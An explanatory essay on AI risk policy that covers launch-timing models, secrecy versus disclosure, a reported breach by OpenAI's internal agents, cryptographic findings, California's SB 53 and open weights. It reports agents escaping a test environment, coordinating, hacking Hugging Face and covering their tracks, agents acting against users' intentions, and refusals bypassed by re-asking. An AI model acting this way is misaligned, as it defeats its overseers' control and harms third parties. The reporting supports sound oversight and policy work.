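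The example treats every benefit of superintelligence as a matter of life and death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered wealth as well. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% (*g*) and carries a 1% risk of extinction (δ). Society should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ,

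where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level, *c*. Jones puts this at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. Since *g*/δ is 10, society should keep going until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), society should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If extra money loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, the ratio of growth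 to risk, *g*/δ, is only 5, and society shouldn't start at all.

In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they directly offset the risk of dying. The case for accepting a serious chance of extinction therefore depends mostly on medical advances that extend life.

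That matters for delay, because some of the medicine may not require superintelligence. If weaker AI systems can cut death rates during a slowdown, waiting costs less. Bostrom doubts that they would do so quickly, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. (The same obstacles would presumably slow down the benefits of superintelligence, at least at first.)

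Jones compares using AI with not using it, and acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that the corrected results showed pauses to be worthwhile in some cases where the original results had not.

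### When would people alive today want to launch?

In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

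Bostrom has said that the 97% figure isn't meant as an acceptable level of risk, and the paper then considers the option of waiting. The table shows the delay that maximises the expected remaining life of people now alive, for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. A rate of 10% means a year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
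|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and doesn't need to last long when it is very fast. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, because those 1,400 years then count for less, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

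The value of extra time depends heavily on the death rate used. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate. Carlsmith thinks this is too high by enough to matter. The 40-year average is realistic, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so a constant 2.5% puts too many deaths in the first few years. The actual rate is a better guide for short delays.

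With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months. If the death rate is instead 0.8%, it gives nearly eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. (The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because a fixed group of people dies faster as it ages.) So even if only people now alive count, the case for haste is much weaker than the paper's tables suggest.

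Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the position of Bostrom's paper accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. Some of its results are hard to accept. In one version, with safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50% or more, people should launch while there is still about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. But Bostrom doesn't claim that this settles what the world should do. The paper deliberately leaves out everyone not yet born, and lists many ways a real pause could go wrong.

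### Counting future generations

Bostrom had considered future people in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he argued that delaying technology loses an enormous amount of value, because a civilisation spread across the galaxies could support vast numbers of lives. But such a civilisation could last for billions of years, so a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

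On this view, the deaths of individuals during a delay are still bad, but they barely affect the total. The chance that something else destroys civilisation first, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, matters much more. Carlsmith puts this at about 0.1% a year. If we use that in place of the death rate in the earlier example, and assume that superintelligence would remove these other dangers, a year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers a 20% risk by 0.08 percentage points. That is an eighth of the reduction needed to justify the wait for people now alive.

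Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turned this comparison into a rule for when to stop waiting. Humanity should launch when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as other dangers would lower the chance of surviving until the launch. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, while other dangers pose a 0.1% risk each year, the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%. If the other dangers pose a 0.5% risk each year, it is after about 14 years, when the risk from AI is 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

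The other dangers may also grow during the delay. For example, AI systems built before the pause could make it easier to design biological weapons, and defences might not keep up. Carlsmith mentions this as a reason to start any pause before such systems exist. It is also a reason not to demand proof of safety before resuming, since removing the last fraction of a percent of AI risk could take longer than it is worth.

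In these models, giving future generations more weight can justify taking more risk. When Jones does so, the highest acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because so many future people would live longer. This result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If society can wait and then use a safer version, those future people get longer lives either way, which removes most of the reason to take the risk.

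A 29-year delay is far longer than Carlsmith thinks governments could enforce. Over the few years that might be feasible, the choice between present and future people matters less than it seems. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay lowers it by two percentage points. That is about three times the reduction needed to make the year worthwhile for people now alive, and 25 times the reduction needed for future generations. If the risk starts at 2%, the first year lowers it by only 0.2 points, which is enough for future generations but not for people now alive.

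## Does secrecy about AI systems raise or lower risk?

Extra time makes AI safer only if the people who could spot a problem know enough to look for it. When a company uses a model only in-house, it largely decides who knows enough to do that. The dispute is more about whether a developer may keep quiet about what its best systems can do and what has gone wrong with them than about whether it publishes their weights.

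### What secrecy protects

Copying a finding takes much less work than making it. A company may spend months discovering that a training method works, and a rival who reads about it can try it the same week. The same is true of a new way to attack software. Leaving out the details gives only limited protection, because others who know that something is possible have a better idea of where to look. Keeping a finding secret leaves the developer free to publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone.

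Announcements may also spur rivals, who in some of the race models cut their precautions when they learn that the race is close.

Theft is the most concrete worry. Suppose Larch, the imaginary company with the hacking model, has a one-year lead over a careless rival and plans to spend six months of it on safety testing. If the rival steals the weights on the first day, Larch loses its lead and has to choose between finishing its tests and staying ahead. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Anthropic points out that nobody can withdraw released weights, and the same is true of stolen ones.

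The Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this reasoning broadly. In November 2018 Nate Soares announced, in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, that the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone deliberately decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Soares feared that a better understanding of how intelligent systems work would help people build them before anyone could align them. He also wanted researchers to follow their ideas without stopping to ask whether each one was safe to share.

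Two years later the institute reported that its leaders considered the work largely a failure. Its secrecy probably hurt nobody, since it had no powerful systems to hide. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas were bad or whether a critic could have fixed them, and the field learned very little from several years of work.

### Kokotajlo's case against

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project. In his April 2025 post, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that companies were already waiting three to nine months to announce new capabilities. He expected them to wait longer with AGI because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use it to automate their research and build something stronger.

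Only a few dozen people would then work out whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously, and would invite few outside experts because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. Those physicists could calculate from physical laws, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a training run will produce, so he expects the arguments inside an AGI project to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

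Some misaligned systems don't try to hide their faults, and people can correct those by trial and error, but others would try to hide theirs. Kokotajlo thinks one such system could be catastrophic if it were more capable than its overseers and they had already trusted it with wide access. He expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few.

Secrecy is dangerous on this view even if the AI does exactly what it is told, because only a handful of people would be giving it instructions. They might begin with good intentions, make some reckless decisions, and then fear prosecution if they gave up power. They could ask the AI how to avoid prosecution. Telling the president wouldn't necessarily help, because a president who has agreed that the project must stay secret from China will probably regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

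Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would cause an intense race that somebody careless would win, and because the best defence against bad people was for good people to reach AGI first. By 2025 he thought competitors would race about as hard as they could whatever anybody announced, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also expected the Chinese government to find out despite any secrecy, just as Soviet spies found out about the Manhattan Project while its leaders kept it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding.

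That comparison is good evidence that secrecy can keep out overseers more effectively than rivals, but weaker evidence that it achieves nothing against rivals. The Soviet Union had excellent spies and still took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb. A rival could likewise know that a company has AGI without having its weights.

The claim that every company is already racing as fast as it can also looks too strong. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, so at least one leading company was willing to go slower than it could, and fear can make such a company speed up. Kokotajlo's conclusion can still hold if the extra scrutiny does more good than the extra haste does harm.

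Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest AI systems can do and to be able to criticise the people making the decisions, but he would keep the weights secret so that terrorists can't get them. Under his proposals, a company would publish its best internal test results once its models passed certain scores. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish a safety case, meaning its full argument for why its systems don't endanger anyone, and let employees criticise that case in public without clearance. Kokotajlo thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. He is less confident in these proposals than in the argument behind them, and the number of researchers is an obvious weak point, since a spy would be hard to spot among ten thousand accounts.

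One reader of the AI Futures Project post doubted that publicity would spread power. The reader argued that whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power, and that the public has no reliable way to take part in that choice. The reader added that if a company announced what it had, the president might take over the project. This is a serious objection to relying on publicity alone, but publicity still seems necessary because people can't demand a say in a project they have never heard of.

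### Models that never leave the building

Also in April 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The report found almost no governance of internal deployment. In other dangerous industries, regulation covers internal activities too. A laboratory, for example, needs permission to keep certain pathogens even if it never sells anything.

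Stix and colleagues worried most about two outcomes. First, a misaligned model that does AI research could influence its own successors while human overseers, unable to keep up with its output, approve work they have barely read. Second, a company could gain enormous power without anyone noticing. Progress in AI had been fairly easy to follow from outside, but a company that automates its research can speed up without hiring thousands of people or launching a product. The report recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, control who may use such models and for what, and share selected information with governments.

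Companies have since shown that they can give outsiders access to their internal systems without publishing anything sensitive. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, released a report on the risks of agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

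### What the Hugging Face breach revealed

Weeks later, OpenAI had the kind of failure Apollo Research had warned about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

Secrecy towards outsiders didn't cause the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The attack came on 11 July, and the company took about another week to understand it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI has admitted some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A duty to report every escape from a test environment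 might have helped, because somebody would have had to write down in May why the agents were online. A promise to disclose every attack wouldn't have helped until OpenAI recognised that one had happened.

Afterwards OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to its offices. They had six days to study more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list the other limits. The researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity started earlier and continued later. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. They also had to leave much of the reading to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s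 bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

The investigation supports Kokotajlo's point about numbers better than any analogy does. The researchers' view changed substantially over the six days, and they didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. OpenAI's understanding changed too. It first treated the breach as mainly a security problem and later as a case of misalignment. The three experts were still revising their account when their time ran out, so a few more weeks or a few more experts would probably have led to further changes.

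OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its own 38-page report and supporting the publication of METR's 91-page report. But it also chose the investigators and set their terms. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, argued that the most important part, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, may have been outside their scope. METR notes in a footnote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. Investigators who need to be invited back are in a weaker position than those with a legal right to enter, though this doesn't mean the researchers held anything back.

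Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents did, for any researcher to study. Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed by late July. The records would show how the agents cooperated, but they would also contain methods for breaking into real systems. METR's proposal avoids most of that problem by letting independent investigators run the models involved and examine their training data, then giving the public the conclusions.

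There is little sign that disclosing the breach made rivals speed up. Anthropic and Meta reported smaller incidents of their own, and Anthropic said it had put the brakes on AI testing, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Gizmodo also accused both leading companies of paying lip service to guardrails while continuing internal development. It makes sense that disclosure wouldn't speed rivals up, because an account of a failure doesn't teach them how to build a better model. Fear of spurring rivals is a reason to be careful about announcing breakthroughs, but not a good reason to hide accidents.

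### Announcing a model but limiting its use

Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model but gave some defenders access through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to find flaws in software before criminals do. The founding partners included Microsoft, Google and Apple, and the project later grew to around 200 organisations. Within weeks it had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

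This approach gives defenders a head start, which seems worth having given the number of flaws. It does less for a hospital or a small software company that isn't on the list, and it stops working once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

More than 40 security experts made a similar objection in June, after a US government directive took Anthropic's best models out of use. In a letter described in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that other leading models had the same weakness that prompted the order, and that the order therefore took a tool away from defenders without reducing any real risk. A company's own restrictions also have to pass that test, so holding a model back makes sense for about as long as nobody else has one like it.

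### The dispute over broken codes

Cryptography is a harder case because disclosing an AI's capability can be almost the same as revealing the dangerous details. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. If an AI finds a shortcut, people who depend on the encryption need to know, but the same information would help anyone who wants to read their messages.

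In July 2026, Anthropic faced an easy case of the choice between secrecy and openness. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to use. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted that week by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world was already moving to "post-quantum" encryption, designed to resist future quantum computers, and could find out which of the new schemes were sound before relying on them.

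In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some of those new schemes. Rumours got out, and for several days people speculated that AI had broken the internet's security. Anthropic then published the work, and a group of respected cryptographers concluded that it did not break any deployed standard in practice. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wished that everybody had waited quietly for the disclosure. The private stage caused a panic, but it also let independent experts give a verdict almost as soon as the public saw the findings.

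In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed a separate and more serious set of discoveries. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards.

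The government had known for months, and VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks began in the summer. The companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power, and officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took it to mean that the tests were continuing.

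Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supported being careful about disclosure but not slowing discovery. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it. The method doesn't become stronger if friendly researchers stop trying, and Goldwasser doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

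The way the weaknesses were found supports her view. Two companies found them independently, and VandeHei reports that Google had also made faster-than-expected progress. Something that several groups can find within months of each other is unlikely to stay exclusive to one of them. Companies also have to test how well a model can attack codes before they release it, because otherwise their customers will find out first.

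There was still some sense in the request for a pause, because a spy can steal a finished attack and has less to steal until someone finishes it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. Stopping short of a working attack could give the companies time for most of that move if hostile researchers are a year behind, but it would achieve almost nothing if those researchers are a month behind. There is therefore a reasonable case, consistent with Goldwasser's distinction, for continuing to look for weaknesses without spending vast amounts of computing power on exploiting one.

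The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls faced a similar choice in 1940, when they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and didn't publish the answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has compared their position to that of people who find ways to break codes with quantum computers, according to the blog extrasmall0. Security experts told him that publishing is better, because openness has usually helped defenders more than attackers. That is good advice when defenders can fix the flaw quickly, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years. The delay is a reason both to withhold the method and to warn people early.

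Defenders can act on a warning without seeing the attack. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption on 2 December, and organisations can follow that advice without knowing what the companies found. But the warning came months after the government first heard of the problem, and that delay helped anyone recording encrypted messages to read later.

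The public also has to take the reassurance on trust. Outside cryptographers had checked the lattice results, but the two companies named none who had checked the withheld weaknesses, and both companies have a commercial interest in keeping the public calm. VandeHei reports that the NSA also vets unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, so outsiders can't judge that vetting either. A panel of independent experts could examine the findings under confidentiality and publish only its verdict. The companies could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that they have a solution without revealing it. Google seems to have done that with a quantum attack, according to extrasmall0.

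### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some of this disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

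The public learns much less about models used only inside a company. The company's framework has to address the danger of such a model evading oversight, but the release report isn't due until outsiders can use the model. Before then, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. European rules may have a similar gap, since Constantin notes that they may not cover the unreleased model OpenAI blamed for the breach.

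Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to The Indian Express, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, complained after the breach that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. That is true under federal law, but less clear in California. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents covered their tracks during a test of their hacking skills. There is a decent argument that the law applied to them, but a company's lawyers could easily dispute it.

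Even a report that arrives on time mostly contains the developer's conclusions about itself. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services a right to run the model, read the transcripts or send in investigators. In the Hugging Face case, the conclusions kept changing as outsiders saw more of the transcripts.

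## Does publishing research and model weights make AI safer?

Publishing research or model weights gives outsiders part of the technology, while publishing an incident report gives them information about how a developer is behaving. OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work, arguing that powerful AI would be safer in many hands than in a few.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk, then co-chairs of OpenAI, explained to the journalist Steven Levy why they wanted AI to be widely available. They accepted that some people would misuse it, but Altman expected most to use it well, so that many AIs could restrain the occasional bad one, much as ordinary people collectively restrain criminals. He was more afraid of a single AI far stronger than all the others, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or someone malicious gained control of it.

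### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander objected within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips testing. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers join him and give him a big lead. But if he publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing it.

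Alexander thought openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because the main worry would then be who owned it. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI went from animal-level to superhuman intelligence in perhaps a month. In that case, giving everyone an AI would achieve little, since nobody would control theirs for long. He was less worried about monopoly, and pointed out that competitors had overtaken Microsoft and that governments break up companies that get too strong. I think he worried too little about a company that gains power gradually and with the government's help.

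The argument also assumed that anyone with the plans could build the machine. Hibbard replied in March 2016 that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and Alexander has since reached a similar view. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explains that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Because frontier training needs so much computing power, most people who download a model can use it but can't turn it into a better one. He now describes himself as neutral about open weights.

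### OpenAI changes its mind

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, accepted much of Alexander's argument in private. In a January 2016 email to Musk, he wrote that opening everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for now, partly because it helped recruitment (extract in Willison, 2024).

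OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, withheld GPT-3's, and returned to open weights in 2025 with gpt-oss. Meta published its Llama models but later kept Muse Spark closed, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* recounts. These reversals fit Alexander's argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that companies want to make money from models that were expensive to build.

### How sharing can cost a leader its pause

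In the 2017 paper where he separated six kinds of openness, Bostrom judged them by their effect on two problems. The control problem is roughly what people now call alignment. The political problem is how to get the people who control AI to use it for the common good.

If every developer can use the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that building and testing an AI's controls takes six months after the rest of it works. A leader nine months ahead can do this and still launch first. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to four months, it has to skip some of the work or let a rival launch first. The more rivals are close behind, the more likely it is that one of them will launch without controls.

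A narrow lead also rules out precautions that make an AI perform worse. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and a leader can accept that slowdown for a while only if no competitor is close behind.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique, applied this reasoning to OpenAI. It argued that DeepMind was more dangerous with a serious competitor than without one, and that OpenAI's published results would help create more competitors.

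However, Bostrom thought a believable promise to share the benefits of AI would also give rivals less reason to put speed before safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, reducing enmity in this way can make up for a smaller lead.

### How sharing spreads power

Sharing also makes it less likely that one developer will have the only powerful AI and keep its benefits, though who gains depends on which resources are scarce.

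Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which researchers need *k* separate ideas to build an AI. If each researcher finds ideas at a rate of *r* per year, a group of *n* people has a 1 − exp(−*rny*) chance of finding any particular idea in *y* years. If a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance, a team of ten has a 63% chance, 6.6 times as high. If research is secret and each group has to find three ideas for itself, the team is about 290 (6.6³) times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the team is just 6.6 times as likely, so the lone researcher has a much better relative chance.

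Published research helps small groups only if they can afford the hardware to use it. When computing power is the bottleneck, as it is for frontier models today, published ideas are most useful to companies and governments that already have data centres.

Bostrom also doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. If different developers build AIs from the same published code, those AIs could all have the same fault, and a balance of power among them might not protect people anyway. He thought more independent actors would make it harder for the world to coordinate against dangerous technologies. He judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative on balance for anyone mainly trying to avoid existential catastrophe.

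### Six kinds of openness

Some kinds of sharing can improve safety without doing much to help rivals catch up. Bostrom suggested that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities, because they get clearer feedback when a system fails to work than when it is unsafe. Outside critics may therefore improve safety work more than they speed up the rest of AI development. The table gives his main conclusions.

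| What developers share | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Faster progress, less concentrated power | A closer race | Less costly early than late |
| Data | Much the same | Much the same, plus loss of privacy | Similar, though many data sets suit only one use |
| Safety techniques | More people can use and correct them | They may reveal other secrets | Good |
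| Capabilities | Society can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | More trust between rivals | Few | Good |

Publishing research early in AI's development has few drawbacks because most of it would spread anyway before AI becomes dangerous. A developer could therefore be open at first and become secretive later. But if rivals expect this, early openness gives them no reason to believe that the developer will share the final benefits, and convincing them of that was one of the main reasons to be open. OpenAI's early papers, for example, were useful to other researchers, but publishing them didn't commit the company to sharing GPT-3.

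Model weights don't fit neatly into the table. Publishing them releases a finished model without the full method for training it. This helps a rival build the next frontier model less than published research does, but it makes the current model much easier to misuse.

### The case for open weights

In July 2026, when reports suggested that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open models, technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories argue that open weights let many people look for and fix faults in a model, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Open weights also let customers keep control of their data and switch suppliers, which makes it harder for a few companies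 to dominate.

The Hugging Face breach is a good example of how open weights can help defenders. According to @IT, the company asked closed frontier models to help with its defence, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. A closed developer can avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, but Hugging Face needed help that day.

Model weights are harder to scrutinise than the comparison with open-source software suggests. Programmers can read source code, while weights are billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted before the US government's 2024 report on open models that researchers may need the training data to explain what a model does. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, counted 16 notable open releases in 2026. None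 included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Still, anyone with the weights can study a model's internal workings and retrain it, and developers of closed models seldom allow either.

Publishing model weights also spreads power less widely than the word "open" implies. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. Most people who download it can't run it, but they can rent access, and more than one company can offer it.

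Many signatories would profit from open weights, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out data centres. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed models. These commercial interests don't show whether open weights make AI safer.

### The case against

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it for every user or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the developer can release a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. The developer also can't see who is using the model or block criminals from using it.

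As with stolen weights, anyone can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Retraining isn't always necessary. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that researchers got past these refusals by asking again.

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei opposes banning open weights but disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years.

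In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes the strongest argument for waiting. He expects AI to double the damage a bioterrorist can do well before it increases that damage a thousandfold, and he expects governments to react strongly to the first small attack. Most bioterrorist attacks so far have killed nobody, so the attack that serves as a warning might do fairly little harm. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not happen in time. A ban imposed after the warning would also stop only new releases, leaving copies of existing models in circulation. Waiting is therefore safer when the model used in the first attack isn't capable of enabling a catastrophic one.

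### What tests of open models found

AISI compared open and closed models at hacking by giving them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also let models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, open models had lagged behind closed ones by six to ten months.

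Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was much less capable.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the frontier. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average.

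These comparisons understate what an open release adds for a criminal, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, and the public versions of those models would give less help than the scores suggest. However, the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study by Epoch AI in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. This is good evidence that open models can already help attackers in practice. It also suggests that developers could defend users without restricting AI, by sending out updates sooner after publishing the fixes.

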